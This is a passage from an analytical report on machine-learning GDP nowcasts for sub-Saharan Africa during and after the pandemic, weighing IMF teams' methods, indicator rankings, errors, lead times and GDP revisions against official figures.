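The conditional method gives Ghana half the credit because Kenya's PMI can be worked out from Ghana's. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats this as a flaw, since the model never uses Ghana's PMI. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers both methods useful, because marginal values describe the model itself and conditional values can reveal links between predictors.

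*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows that the marginal method also has a weakness, because it relies on predictions for situations that could not occur. For Nigeria, it would combine a COVID-19 dummy of one with oil prices from 2012. No such quarter exists, so the data cannot show whether the model's prediction for it is sensible. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers still disagree about which method to use, and the results can differ greatly.

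Barhoumi and colleagues describe the Nigerian decomposition without specifying a method. The predictors include PMIs from several countries and two measures of commodity prices. Related series like these tend to move together, so the total contribution of a group is more reliable than the contribution of any one series.

This matters more when economists use Shapley values to choose predictors, as Polo and colleagues do for the Gulf states. They remove indicators whose contributions are consistently low and refit the model, until about 10 to 15 remain. Later, if an indicator contributes almost nothing for two quarters in a row, they test a substitute from the same sector. But an indicator close to its normal level contributes little even if it is important. A series on border closures would have contributed nothing in 2019, so this rule could have led to its replacement just before the pandemic.

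### Rankings of indicators

Shapley values measure how much each predictor contributes to a single nowcast. Buell and colleagues instead rank predictors by their importance to the whole model, and conclude that alternative data such as shipping, mobile payments and Google searches are more important than traditional macroeconomic variables.

For random forests and XGBoost, they use impurity-based importance, which measures how much the splits on each predictor reduce the squared error. In the oil exporter's tree, the split on the PMI provides 72 points of the 83-point reduction in the sum of squared errors, so the PMI gets 87 percent of the importance and oil gets 13 percent.

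The published rankings list the top 20 predictors in each model, counting each month or two-week period of a series separately. In South Africa, the previous quarter's growth came first in both models, followed mainly by the exchange rate, imports and exports. In Nigeria, the exchange rate took the top four places in the random forest and first place in XGBoost. Kenya is the exception because payments data filled most of the places, although inflation came first in the random forest and second in XGBoost.

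Alternative series could fill many of the top 20 places because the team included so many of them, so the table compares the number in the top 20 with the number expected if the rankings were random. Payments include cards, mobile money, cheques and electronic transfers.

| Country and type of data | Share of all predictors | Places expected by chance | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
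| South Africa, Google searches | 18 of 74 | 4.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Nigeria, Google searches | 15 of 51 | 5.9 | 0 | 5 |
| Kenya, Google searches | 9 of 142 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya, payments | 84 of 142 | 11.8 | 15 | 15 |

Google searches did no better than chance in any country, and in the random forests they did worse. Payments in Kenya did somewhat better than chance. None of these models included shipping, so the rankings contain no evidence on it. The claim that alternative data outweigh traditional variables therefore holds only for payments in Kenya.

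### Weaknesses of impurity-based importance

Correlated predictors share their importance. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), a group of equivalent predictors divides its importance equally, so each member's score falls as the group grows. If the oil exporter's dataset had seven identical copies of the PMI and a forest chose among them at random, each copy would get about 12 percent. Oil would then rank first with 13 percent, even though the PMI is far more informative.

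Kenya's 84 payments predictors are correlated, since the number and value of card transactions usually rise together, so payments as a whole may matter more than their individual ranks suggest. Adding up the importance of the predictors within each type of data would give a fairer comparison, and Buell and colleagues list a breakdown by data category as future work.

Small samples cause a different bias. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that trees overestimate how much a split reduces error when few observations are left in a group, and that predictors with many distinct values look more important than they are. Such predictors offer more places to split, so at least one split is more likely to fit the data by luck. With 35 quarters, an exchange rate that never repeats offers 34 possible splits, while a yes-or-no variable offers one.

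The exchange rate also takes up six columns and was apparently included in levels, so in Nigeria a split on it may do little more than separate the years before the naira's 2016 devaluation from those after it.

Other importance measures do not solve the problem of correlation. Permutation importance measures how much the model's error rises when one predictor's values are shuffled. If two predictors carry the same information, shuffling one may barely raise the error because the model can still use the other. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) cites experiments in which permutation and impurity measures both performed poorly as correlation increased. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) found no consensus on how to interpret importance when predictors are correlated.

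### Other ways to judge an indicator

A more direct test is to fit the model with and without a group of data and compare the errors on new quarters. Fotopoulou, Maduako and colleagues (2026) did this for night-time lights in *Nowcasting Economic Growth with Machine Learning and Satellite Data*, and found that a random forest that included them estimated quarterly GDP growth significantly more accurately than one with traditional indicators alone. The same test for Kenya would remove all 84 payments predictors at once, so correlation among them would not matter.

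Attolico puts confidence intervals around importance scores for Singapore by resampling blocks of consecutive quarters and recalculating the scores. If the intervals for the second and tenth predictors overlap heavily, the ranking of those two predictors means little. Kenya has 35 quarters of data, so its intervals would probably be wide.

*Nowcasting Growth Using the Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (2026), an IMF paper on Tanzania, estimates the probability that each predictor belongs in the model. These inclusion probabilities show how uncertain the choice of predictors is, which a ranking does not. But two nearly identical series can split the probability between them, so each may look unnecessary even when one of them belongs in the model.

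## How close the nowcasts came in 2020 and 2021

In September 2020, Barhoumi and colleagues estimated that the region's GDP fell 2.1 percent in the year to the second quarter. The actual fall was 8.5 percent. Their estimates for 2021 were much closer, but 2021 was an easier year to nowcast, and not every estimate in their 2022 paper is a real prediction.

The table shows what the team knew when it made each estimate. "Made at the time" means the official figure had not yet come out. "Reconstructed" means the team made the estimate later but gave the model GDP data only up to the previous quarter. "Fitted" means the data used to estimate the model already included the outcome.

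| Economy and period | Estimate (percent) | Outcome (percent) | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, April–June 2020 | −2.1 | −8.5 | Made at the time |
| Region, May–July 2020 | −1.2 | No figure | Made at the time |
| Nigeria, April–June 2020 | About −2 | −6.1 | Fitted |
| Botswana, April–June 2020 | About −19 | −24.0 | Reconstructed |
| Region, April–June 2021 | About 10 | No figure | Made after Angola, Nigeria and South Africa had published |
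| Region, July–September 2021 | 3.6 | No figure | Made at the time |
| Nigeria, June–August 2021 | About 4 | 4.0 (July–September) | Made at the time |

Some regional rows have no outcome because statistical offices publish GDP by country. IMF staff calculated the −8.5 percent from the figures for their 11 countries.

### The region in spring 2020

A chart in the 2020 draft shows the region's nowcast growth at 2.0 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and −2.1 percent in the second. That is a drop of 4.1 points, about two-fifths of the actual drop of about 10.5 points.

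By 11 September 2020, the date of the draft, the region's two largest economies had already published much worse figures. Nigeria's second-quarter GDP was 6.10 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigerian Gross Domestic Product Report (Q2 2020)*. South Africa's GDP fell 16.4 percent from the previous quarter. The headline figure of 51 percent is an annualized rate, the fall that would result if GDP kept shrinking at that pace for four quarters. Politicsweb's *GDP in 2nd quarter 2020 fell by 51,0%*, a copy of the statistical office's statement, also puts GDP in the first half of the year 8.7 percent below its 2019 level. Since first-quarter GDP was almost unchanged from a year earlier, second-quarter GDP must have been about 17 percent lower than a year earlier.

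These two figures rule out a regional fall of only 2.1 percent. At purchasing power parity, South Africa produces roughly a quarter of the 11 countries' GDP and Nigeria roughly a third, so the two countries together lowered the region's growth by about 6.3 points. The other nine would have had to grow by about 10 percent for the region to shrink by only 2.1 percent.

The 2022 figure of −8.5 percent implies that the other nine shrank by about 5 percent on average. Later releases are consistent with this. Kenya's GDP fell by 5.7 percent, according to the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *Quarterly Gross Domestic Product* (2020), and Botswana's fell by 24 percent. Duddy's *Economy loses nearly N$6bn in second quarter* reported that Namibia's was 32 billion Namibian dollars, about 4 billion lower than a year earlier, which is a fall of about 11 percent.

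The estimate of −1.2 percent for May to July was also too high. Nigeria's growth was −3.62 percent in the third quarter, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigerian Gross Domestic Product Report*. If growth was steady within each quarter, Nigeria's GDP in May to July was about 5.3 percent lower than a year earlier. Nigeria has a weight of one third, so this takes 1.8 points off regional growth. The other ten countries would have had to grow overall for regional growth to reach −1.2 percent.

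The draft got the direction right. It projected that activity began to recover in July, and Nigeria's year-on-year fall was smaller in the third quarter than in the second.

### What the ten indicators did not measure

Several of the draft's ten indicators were market prices for oil, industrial materials, shares and currencies. These fell sharply in March and April and then began to recover, while many shops, hotels and borders were still closed. Oil was well above its April low by July, and the draft describes financial conditions as improving. A model that relies on prices would therefore date the recovery too early.

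The business surveys had a similar problem, since Nigeria's July reading of 50 meant only that conditions had stopped getting worse.

Local information was also limited. The draft lists no activity data for Angola, Cameroon or Tanzania, and none of the data it lists measure diamond sales, tourism or informal trade.

The team did have better evidence of the lockdowns. The draft reports the fall in South African tax revenue, in seaborne imports and in nitrogen dioxide, and Barhoumi and colleagues later added flight arrivals and an Oxford University index of how strict government restrictions were. As with Google's mobility reports, they used these series only to describe the crisis. The Oxford index has the same drawback as the mobility reports, because it did not exist before 2020.

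The history of the other series was misleading in a different way. During the commodity price slump of 2015–16, exporters earned less but businesses stayed open. Similar readings in April 2020 coincided with closed markets and empty roads, and output fell much more.

### How the method changed by 2022

By 2022 the team had replaced its single regional model with four. A single model fits the same relationship to South Africa and Nigeria, although South Africa's fall was almost three times as deep. The team also tested more types of model, chose local predictors for its country examples, and allowed for a COVID-19 dummy.

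These changes probably helped, but the paper cannot show by how much, because the data changed too. By then the sample included the lockdown quarter, so the new models could fit the fall instead of predicting it. The paper's regional chart shows estimates that closely follow growth up to early 2021, but for most of that period the data the models used already included the actual growth figures.

A cleaner test would have been to run the 2022 method on the data available in August 2020 and compare the result with −2.1. The team did something similar for Botswana, but not for the region as a whole.

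### Nigeria in the second quarter of 2020

The 2022 paper reports that its model for Nigeria showed a fall of about 2 percent, while the actual fall was about 6 percent. It presents this as a partial success because even a 2 percent fall was exceptional and would have alerted policymakers to a turning point.

The −2 is almost certainly a fitted value rather than a forecast. The paper nowcasts the summer of 2021, so Nigeria's sample probably ran to the second quarter of that year.

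The estimate of −2 percent comes from the chart for the whole period, which shows the final model, refitted to all the quarters. The data used to fit the boosted trees therefore included the 6.1 percent fall, but the trees still reproduced only a third of it.

The COVID-19 dummy does not seem to have helped much. It presumably equaled 1 both in the second quarter of 2020, when GDP fell by 6.1 percent, and in the second quarter of 2021, when GDP grew by 5.01 percent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. A tree that separates pandemic quarters from normal ones puts the collapse and the rebound in the same group, and their average is close to zero.

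A true forecast in July 2020 would probably have been no better, because an average of past growth rates cannot be lower than the lowest rate in the sample, and Nigeria's worst quarter in the 2016 recession was a fall of a little over 2 percent. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, by contrast, had predicted a fall of 6 percent before the official release.

### Botswana in the second quarter of 2020

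Botswana provides the best evidence for the IMF team's method. Using GDP data only up to the first quarter of 2020, the team's support vector machine estimated second-quarter growth of about −19 percent, which Choi and Iyer round to −20. Growth was 2.6 percent in the first quarter, according to Statistics Botswana, and the official figure for the second was −24.0 percent, so the estimate captured about four-fifths of the drop.

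This is still a reconstruction, because the team probably used the outcome when it chose the model.

The size of the estimate also depends on other countries' figures. The Shapley values attribute most of the estimated fall to GDP in India and the United States and to Botswana's diamond exports. India's economy shrank by about 24 percent in the same quarter, which gave the model an extreme value for one of Botswana's main diamond markets. Nigeria's model had no comparable series. Its only Indian data were on trade, and its other predictors were mostly surveys and prices.

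Botswana's model had a second advantage because its sample probably included an earlier slump, when diamond demand collapsed in the global financial crisis and the country's main diamond company stopped its mines for several weeks in early 2009. The data start in the second quarter of 2008. If that is the first quarter of growth rates, the sample covers the whole slump. If it is the first quarter of GDP levels, growth rates begin a year later and the sample misses the start of 2009 but covers the rest of that year. Either way, the model could learn what happens to Botswana's GDP when diamond exports fall, whereas Nigeria's data before 2020 contained nothing like a lockdown.

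However, the fall in 2020 was deeper than the one in 2009. Your Botswana's *Botswana economy in worst contraction since independence* describes it as the largest on record. The depth of the fall may explain part of the 5-point miss, along with damage outside mining. Output fell by 60.2 percent in mining and by 40.3 percent in trade, hotels and restaurants, according to Statistics Botswana. Based on their first-quarter shares of GDP, 15.5 and 19.5 percent, mining took about 9 points off growth and trade, hotels and restaurants about 8. Diamond exports measure the mining loss directly but are only a weak guide to the loss in trade, hotels and restaurants.

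### The rebound and its base effect

The base effect was largest in the second quarter of 2021, a year after the lockdowns. If GDP falls by 8.5 percent, it has to grow by 9.3 percent to return to its old level, because 1 ÷ 0.915 is 1.093. The regional nowcast for the second quarter of 2021 was about 10 percent, so nearly all of it was base effect:

(1 − 0.085) × (1 + 0.10) = 1.007

GDP would have been only 0.7 percent higher than in the second quarter of 2019. Before the pandemic, the region was growing by about that much every three months.

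The same calculation for Nigeria gives 0.939 × 1.050 = 0.986. Growth of 5 percent, which would be strong in an ordinary year, left GDP 1.4 percent lower than two years before. South Africa would have needed growth of about 20 percent to make up for its 17 percent fall, and Botswana would have needed almost 32 percent.

A model can easily produce a high nowcast for that quarter once it includes a series that captures the base effect, and anyone who knew the 2020 figure could have predicted about 9 percent without a model. The nowcast of 10 percent was also partly redundant. Barhoumi and colleagues note that Angola, Nigeria and South Africa had already published their figures for the quarter by the time the paper was written. These countries make up three of the four parts of the regional estimate, so only the group of eight was still uncertain.

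The third-quarter nowcast of 3.6 percent was a better test because the base effect was fading and a third wave of infections had reached the region, but no regional total exists to compare it with. The IMF later put growth for 2021 at a little under 5 percent. If the second- and third-quarter nowcasts were both right, growth in the first and last quarters must have averaged about 2.5 percent, which is plausible. This is a weak check because many other combinations of quarters would give the same annual figure, and that figure covers the whole region rather than the 11 countries in the nowcasts.

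Nigeria again allows a closer comparison. The model put growth at about 4 percent for June to August 2021, and the official figure for July to September was 4.0 percent. The periods share only two months, so even a perfect nowcast would differ from the official figure by a point if year-on-year growth was 3 points lower in September than in June. The paper's Shapley decomposition also gives 4.3 percent for the third quarter, which may be the same estimate before rounding. In that case, the error is at most 0.3 points.

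Simple rules would have done worse. Repeating the second quarter's growth rate gives 5.0 percent, a miss of 1 point. Assuming that GDP would stay 1.4 percent below its 2019 level gives 2.3 percent (0.986 ÷ 0.964), a miss of 1.7 points. The team made the estimate before the official release, using a model chosen on earlier quarters, so it is the most convincing result in the paper. But it covers only one quarter, in a year when growth was returning to its normal range.

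*Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, from Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, later moved the base year of the national accounts from 2010 to 2019 and put growth at −6.96 percent for 2020 and 0.95 percent for 2021. The new figures show almost no rebound, with GDP in 2021 still 6 percent lower than in 2019. The published highlights give only annual growth, so they can't be used to rescore the nowcasts for each quarter. The close match in the summer of 2021 therefore holds only for the figures available at the time.

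### Five countries in the first quarter of 2020

Buell and colleagues made predictions for the first quarter of 2020 but had no outcomes to compare them with. All five countries had published their figures by the time the paper came out in April 2021, but the team did not add them. Barhoumi and colleagues describe the paper as discussing tools without applying them to the pandemic.

These predictions can be checked against the official figures. The table shows year-on-year growth in percent. The figures for the three-pass filter and the ARMA benchmark are from the factor-model tests.

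| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Uganda | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | −0.3 | 0.7 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Support vector regression | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 | – | – |
| Random forest | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.7 | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.6 | 1.8 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Voting | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Three-pass filter | – | – | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| ARMA | – | – | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| **First official figure** | −0.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

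**South Africa.** GDP shrank by 0.1 percent, according to Mining Weekly's *South Africa's recession deepens in first quarter as mining plummets*, and every model came within about 0.7 percentage points. Buell and colleagues print two different sets of predictions, and the table uses the one from their comparison of model errors. In the other set, the elastic net predicts exactly zero and the remaining models predict falls of 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The voting model's prediction should be close to the average of the other four, as it is in the table's set. In the other set it is identical to XGBoost's, which suggests a copying error. The two sets differ on whether the economy was growing or shrinking, although both are close to the outcome.

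Nigeria's economy grew 1.87 percent in the first quarter of 2020, according to Financial Nigeria. XGBoost's nowcast was off by less than 0.1 percentage points and the random forest's by less than 0.2, while the elastic net's was 1.2 points too low. This fits Buell and colleagues' conclusion that tree-based models do better outside recessions, since the quarter was still a normal one for Nigeria.

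**Kenya.** Growth was 4.9 percent, according to the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics, and every model overestimated it by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Using the 142 predictors, including the payments data, gave no improvement over the ARMA benchmark. Growth was also well below the three-pass filter's narrow interval, which began at 5.6 percent.

The largest error was for Uganda. The filter predicted growth of 5.7 percent for the third quarter of 2019/20, with an interval whose lower end was 3.1 percent. Growth was 1.8 percent, compared with 7.3 percent a year earlier, according to Daily Monitor's *Economic growth slows to 1.8 % in 2019/20 third quarter*. The Uganda Bureau of Statistics later revised the figure to 0.7 percent in *Quarterly Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2020/2021* (2021), which raises the error from about 4 percentage points to 5.

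Farm output explains part of the slowdown, since agricultural growth fell from 8.1 percent to 1.3 percent. Bank credit and deposits, which dominate Uganda's factor, do not react quickly to a poor harvest or to lockdowns in other countries. Buell and colleagues reported that their monthly factors for Uganda, Kenya and Ghana had weakened in early 2020 but were no lower than in earlier slumps, such as Uganda's in November 2016. For Uganda, this greatly understated the slowdown.

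The first figure from Ghana's statistical service was 4.9 percent. The filter was about 1 point too high and the benchmark about 1.6. Of the three factor-model countries, Ghana is the only one where the filter came closer than the benchmark, and the only one where the outcome fell inside the filter's 95 percent interval. The benchmark's intervals contained the outcome in all three countries, but those for Uganda and Ghana were about 13 points wide, enough to include almost any plausible outcome.

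For South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya in the first quarter of 2020, the voting model had an RMSE of about 0.55 percentage points. Assuming that growth stayed the same as in the last quarter of 2019 gives an RMSE of about 0.53, although Kenya's figure for that quarter was not yet in the team's dataset. Machine learning was therefore about as accurate as this simple assumption, in a quarter when the pandemic affected only the last weeks.

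The second quarter of 2020 would have been much harder to nowcast. Kenya's GDP shrank by 5.7 percent, and because the random forest could not predict a decline there, its error would have been more than 5.7 percentage points.

### What other forecasters expected at the time

Economists also forecast these quarters without official data. In Kenya, the median forecast of six economists for first-quarter growth was 4.3 percent, according to BloombergQuint's *Kenya Economy Grows at Slowest Pace Since 2017 as Virus Hits*. That was 0.6 percentage points too low, while the models' estimates were at least 0.6 points too high. The economists knew that flights and flower exports were stopping in March, a month for which the models had incomplete data.

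South Africa's Treasury expected GDP to shrink by 7.2 percent in 2020, according to the same Mining Weekly report on the first quarter, published at the end of June. The first official estimate for the year was a 7.0 percent decline. The models can't be compared directly with the Treasury's forecast, because neither IMF project published a nowcast for South Africa in the second quarter. But the Treasury had forecast the depth of the recession closely, months before the draft's regional estimate appeared.

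The IMF's forecasters were also more pessimistic than its nowcasting team. In April 2020 they expected the region's economy to shrink by 1.6 percent that year, and in June they revised this to 3.2 percent. The June forecast is hard to reconcile with the draft's figure of −2.1 percent for the second quarter, the worst of the year. With growth of 2.0 percent in the first quarter and −2.1 percent in the second, GDP would have had to fall by more than 6 percent in each of the remaining quarters for the year's decline to reach 3.2 percent.

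The IMF's latest figure for 2020 in the 2022 paper is −1.7 percent, so the June forecast was 1.5 points too low for the year. The September nowcast was 6.4 points too high for the quarter. The two errors are only roughly comparable because the annual forecast covers the whole region, including Ethiopia, which kept growing, and other countries outside the group of 11.

Forecasters could also be late to recognize a slump. In December 2020 the World Bank's *Uganda's GDP Contracts Under COVID-19, Investing in Uganda's Youth Key to Recovery* projected that Uganda's economy would shrink by up to 1 percent that year, after growing by 7.5 percent in 2019. It also estimated growth at 2.9 percent for the fiscal year that ended in June. The World Bank could use official data for the first half of 2020, which were not available for the filter's prediction of 5.7 percent for the first quarter.

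Central banks in the region published little evidence of how their own models performed. The South African Reserve Bank posted its nowcasts on an internal blog. Choi and Iyer reported in May 2022 that the Bank of Botswana had begun to produce nowcasts after a workshop with the IMF. The September 2020 draft is therefore the main record of a machine-learning nowcast made at the time for the deepest quarter of the pandemic.

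## How much earlier than official GDP the nowcasts arrived

The lead time of a nowcast is the number of days between the first day on which an economist could compute it and the day on which the statistical office releases GDP. A model that needs a complete set of indicators has to wait for the last one:

lead time = GDP release date − release date of the slowest predictor

Share prices are available every evening, but they don't make the nowcast any earlier if another predictor in the same model takes two months to appear.

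### Botswana in 2020, date by date

Botswana's statistical office released GDP for the second quarter of 2020 on the eve of Independence Day, according to Mmegi's *A nasty Independence gift* (2020). Mguni's *Economy shrinks 24%, officially enters recession* (2020) puts the statement on a Tuesday, which makes the date 29 September, 91 days after the quarter ended.

The IMF team's Botswana model used same-quarter GDP for the United States and India. The Bureau of Economic Analysis released the US figure on 30 July, in *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020). India's came out on 31 August, according to Firstpost's *Amid COVID-19 crisis, India's GDP contracts by 23.9% in April-June quarter* (2020).

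| Date in 2020 | Days after the quarter | New information | Days before Botswana's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 July | 5 | June PMIs (oil and share prices are already known) | 86 |
| 30 July | 30 | US GDP, first estimate | 61 |
| 27 August | 58 | US GDP, second estimate | 33 |
| 31 August | 62 | Indian GDP | 29 |
| 29 September | 91 | Botswana's GDP | 0 |

The model's lead time was therefore at most 29 days. It could have been shorter, because the model also uses Botswana's imports, tax revenue, bank loans and diamond exports, and Barhoumi and colleagues do not give release dates for these. Kenya's trade and money supply figures take 41 and 45 days to come out, so India's GDP was probably the slowest series.

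A model with only oil prices, PMIs and share prices would have to wait just for the PMIs, which take about five days in Kenya. Its lead time would have been 86 days, three times as long. But the regional model, which relied mostly on such fast series, missed most of the fall in spring 2020. For Botswana, waiting the extra two months let the model use the foreign GDP figures that drove much of the estimated fall.

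An economist could also have run the Botswana model on 30 July using a forecast for India's figure. India's economy had grown by 5.2 percent in the same quarter of 2019, so a forecast based on its own past would have shown growth of a few percent. The model would then have lost one of its strongest signals.

By the end of August, few people in Botswana needed a model to tell that the economy had shrunk, and Mmegi wrote that economists had long forecast a deep contraction. A nowcast could add an estimate of how much it had shrunk.

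### Prompt statistical offices leave less to gain

The lead time also depends on the statistical office. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics has a publication date of 45 days after the quarter, although Akbal and Giannone list a lag of 56. The IMF team's Nigerian model includes imports from India and the United States. If those trade figures take as long as Kenya's, the lead times are:

| Slowest predictor | GDP after 45 days | GDP after 56 days |
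|---|---|---|
| PMIs (5 days) | 40 | 51 |
| Trade figures (41 days) | 4 | 15 |

Using rolling quarters lengthens the lead over official GDP somewhat. With the same assumptions, an economist could have computed the nowcast for June to August 2021 on 11 October, 34 days before the official third-quarter figure was due. However, that nowcast includes June and leaves out September.

The bureau does not always publish on schedule. The report that states its 45-day rule covers the first quarter of 2025 but is dated July 2025, at least 92 days after the quarter ended. The delay was probably because this was the first quarterly report on the new base year. A nowcast would have been most useful during that delay, but a model fitted to the old GDP series would have been estimating a figure that the bureau was about to replace.

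### When the estimates became public

The September 2020 draft by Barhoumi and colleagues is dated 73 days after the end of the second quarter. That was 18 days before Botswana's GDP release and 13 days before Namibia's, which Duddy reported on 24 September, but three days after South Africa's, which came out on 8 September, according to Statistics South Africa's *Gross domestic product, Second quarter 2020* (2020). Nigeria had also published by then, so the draft came after the official figures for more than half of the 11 countries' output.

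The two later papers came out in April 2021 and May 2022, long after the official figures. IMF staff may well have seen the nowcasts much sooner, but none of the three documents records when a finance ministry or central bank received them.

### Real-time tests and reconstructions

A true real-time test uses only the data that forecasters had at the time. To test a model for 31 August 2020, a researcher loads the series that were public on that day, in the versions available then, chooses and fits the model, records the estimate and moves on to the next date. A reconstruction starts from today's dataset and deletes the GDP figures that had not yet come out. This is much easier, because few African series have an archive of old versions, but it gives the model information that no one had at the time.

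Even a fast, well-funded office like the US Bureau of Economic Analysis revises its figures. It first estimated that US GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9 percent in the second quarter of 2020. Four weeks later, its *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) put the fall at 31.7 percent. Measured against the previous quarter, the fall shrank from 9.5 to 9.1 percent. That change is small for a model of Botswana, but US GDP is only one of the model's dozen or so predictors, and some of the others were probably revised too.

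The main studies combine both kinds of evidence:

| Study | Real time | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Barhoumi and colleagues, 2020 draft | Region, April–June and May–July 2020 | Comparison of models by RMSE |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, 2022 | Region, July–September 2021; Nigeria, June–August 2021 | Botswana, April–June 2020; comparison of models by RMSE |
| Buell and colleagues | Five countries, first quarter of 2020 | Comparison of models by RMSE |
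| Akbal and colleagues | – | 15 African countries, 2019–2022 |
| Botha and colleagues | Models tested on data vintages, South Africa | – |

The real-time entries for the two IMF projects cover a handful of quarters, too few to estimate a typical error, and all the projects' RMSEs come from reconstructions. Buell and colleagues call their test errors "pseudo-out-of-sample" and their predictions for early 2020 true forecasts.

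The documents on Botswana are harder to reconcile. Choi and Iyer write that the framework projected a fall of about 20 percent "at the time". But the 2022 paper suggests that the estimate was reconstructed later, and the September 2020 draft has no separate estimate for Botswana. If it was reconstructed, 29 days is the lead time the model could have had, and no one in Botswana had the estimate in August 2020.

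### How revisions move the target

Botswana's statisticians routinely revise GDP figures when companies send in audited accounts, and the changes are usually small. Between June and September 2020, they revised first-quarter farm growth from −0.6 to 0.3 percent, but total growth stayed at 2.6 percent, according to Statistics Botswana's *Gross Domestic Product* (2020).

Changing the base year has a much larger effect. The office has since moved from 2006 to 2016 prices and adopted a newer international accounting standard. Statistics Botswana's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts growth in the second quarter of 2020 at −27.0 percent, compared with −24.0 percent at first. Other quarters moved even more:

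| Quarter | Year-on-year growth, published September 2020 | Published September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2016 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Third quarter of 2017 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Second quarter of 2019 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| First quarter of 2020 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Second quarter of 2020 | −24.0 | −27.0 |

Across the 18 quarters from early 2016 to mid-2020, the old and new figures have a root mean squared difference of 2.5 percentage points. The IMF team's best model for Botswana had an RMSE of 2.4 against the old figures, so a model that predicted those figures perfectly would have about the same error against the new ones. The last quarter of 2016 accounts for about two-fifths of the squared differences, but without it the root mean squared difference is still 1.9 points.

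The revision also increases the error of the −19 percent nowcast from 5 points to 8, and that of a random walk from 26.6 points to 28.1. On the revised figures, Botswana needed growth of 37 percent, rather than almost 32, to return to its old level. The statistics office now puts growth in the second quarter of 2021 at 37.8 percent.

Nigeria's GDP fell by almost 7 percent in 2020, according to the accounts the National Bureau of Statistics published with a new base year. The first figures for the first three quarters had implied a fall of about 2 percent over the year if the fourth quarter was flat. Finance in Africa, a news site, attributes the difference to better data on industries such as hospitality and transport. In the new accounts, road transport shrank by 51 percent and accommodation and food services by 38 percent.

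Rebasing also changes which indicators matter. It raised Nigeria's nominal GDP for 2019 by 41.7 percent, mostly by adding activity outside the oil industry, and the share of oil and gas fell from 8.6 to 5.9 percent. In the new series, oil and gas output fell by 28 percent in 2020 and by another 39 percent in 2021, when the oil price was recovering. A model refitted to these figures would probably find a weaker link between the oil price and growth than the one that made oil a promising predictor in 2022.

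The bureau also adjusted its old quarterly figures to match the new annual totals. An economist who refits a nowcasting model now has a different GDP figure for every past quarter, so the old RMSEs no longer apply. Forecasters therefore need to state which version of GDP they are predicting. The first release suits a central bank that wants to predict the next announcement, while the latest revision is better for judging how far output fell.

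### Errors as the release date approaches

Measuring the error at several dates before official GDP is released, for example 90, 60 and 30 days ahead, is one way to show how useful early estimates are. Policymakers may as well use the first estimate if the error hardly changes, but they should wait for trade data if those data halve the error.

For Africa, the 2026 Kenyan work comes closest, since its nowcasts become more accurate as the GDP release approaches. That improvement should mostly stop 51 days before the release. In the Kenyan release calendar, the slowest monthly indicators take 48 days and GDP takes 99, so the model receives no new monthly data on the quarter itself in between. Figures for the following months can still help a little, because they show whether a change in growth lasted.

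Neither IMF project from the pandemic reports errors in this way. Buell and colleagues designed their machine-learning models to update whenever a new series appears, but they give only one prediction per model for each quarter. Barhoumi and colleagues estimate a new rolling quarter each month, so their errors cannot be used to tell whether extra data helped.

### What institutions use now

In 2022 Barhoumi and colleagues proposed a regularly updated nowcasting dashboard, country nowcasts for IMF staff, and workshops for governments. The Bank of Botswana had already begun producing its own nowcasts after one such workshop, but Choi and Iyer did not say how often the bank updated them or how accurate they were.

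The second quarter of 2025 would be a good test of the bank's model. GDP fell by 5.3 percent from a year earlier, the steepest fall since the pandemic, according to Reuters' *Botswana economy suffers steep contraction in Q2 on diamond sector woes* (2025). Diamond production fell by 43.1 percent, while the economy outside mining grew by 2.8 percent. Diamond exports, one of the IMF model's predictors, should have shown much of the decline early. Statistics Botswana released the GDP figure on 26 September, 88 days after the quarter ended. That lag was only three days shorter than in 2020, so a nowcast was still about as useful.

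Training has continued. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a regional trade bloc, ran a five-day course in Nairobi from 31 August to 4 September 2026 with the IMF and Britain's Office for National Statistics. Officials came from ten central banks, seven of them in sub-Saharan Africa by the IMF's grouping: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. They learned to build frequent economic indicators from large datasets, particularly mobile money transactions. COMESA's announcement gives no results from models already in use.

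The region's institutions differ in what they publish and how often:

| Institution | Output | Frequency | Evidence on past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Botswana | Own GDP nowcasts, reported in 2022 | Not stated | None given by the IMF |
| National Bank of Rwanda | Nowcasts in staff briefings | Before quarterly policy decisions | Not part of the briefings as described |
| South African Reserve Bank | Nowcasts on an internal blog, described in 2020 | On an automatic schedule | Published comparison with analysts and its own forecasters |
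| Central banks of Ghana and Uganda | Composite activity indices | Monthly | Not applicable, because an index does not predict a GDP figure |
| Ghana Statistical Service | Monthly indicator of growth | Monthly | Not applicable, because it is an official measure |

Ghana's monthly indicator takes about ten weeks to come out, so an early estimate is still useful there. The South African comparison is the closest the table has to a public record of accuracy, and it predates most of the pandemic. A bank could easily keep such a record by saving the date of each nowcast, the estimate and the first official figure. After five years it would have 20 real-time errors, more than either IMF project had.
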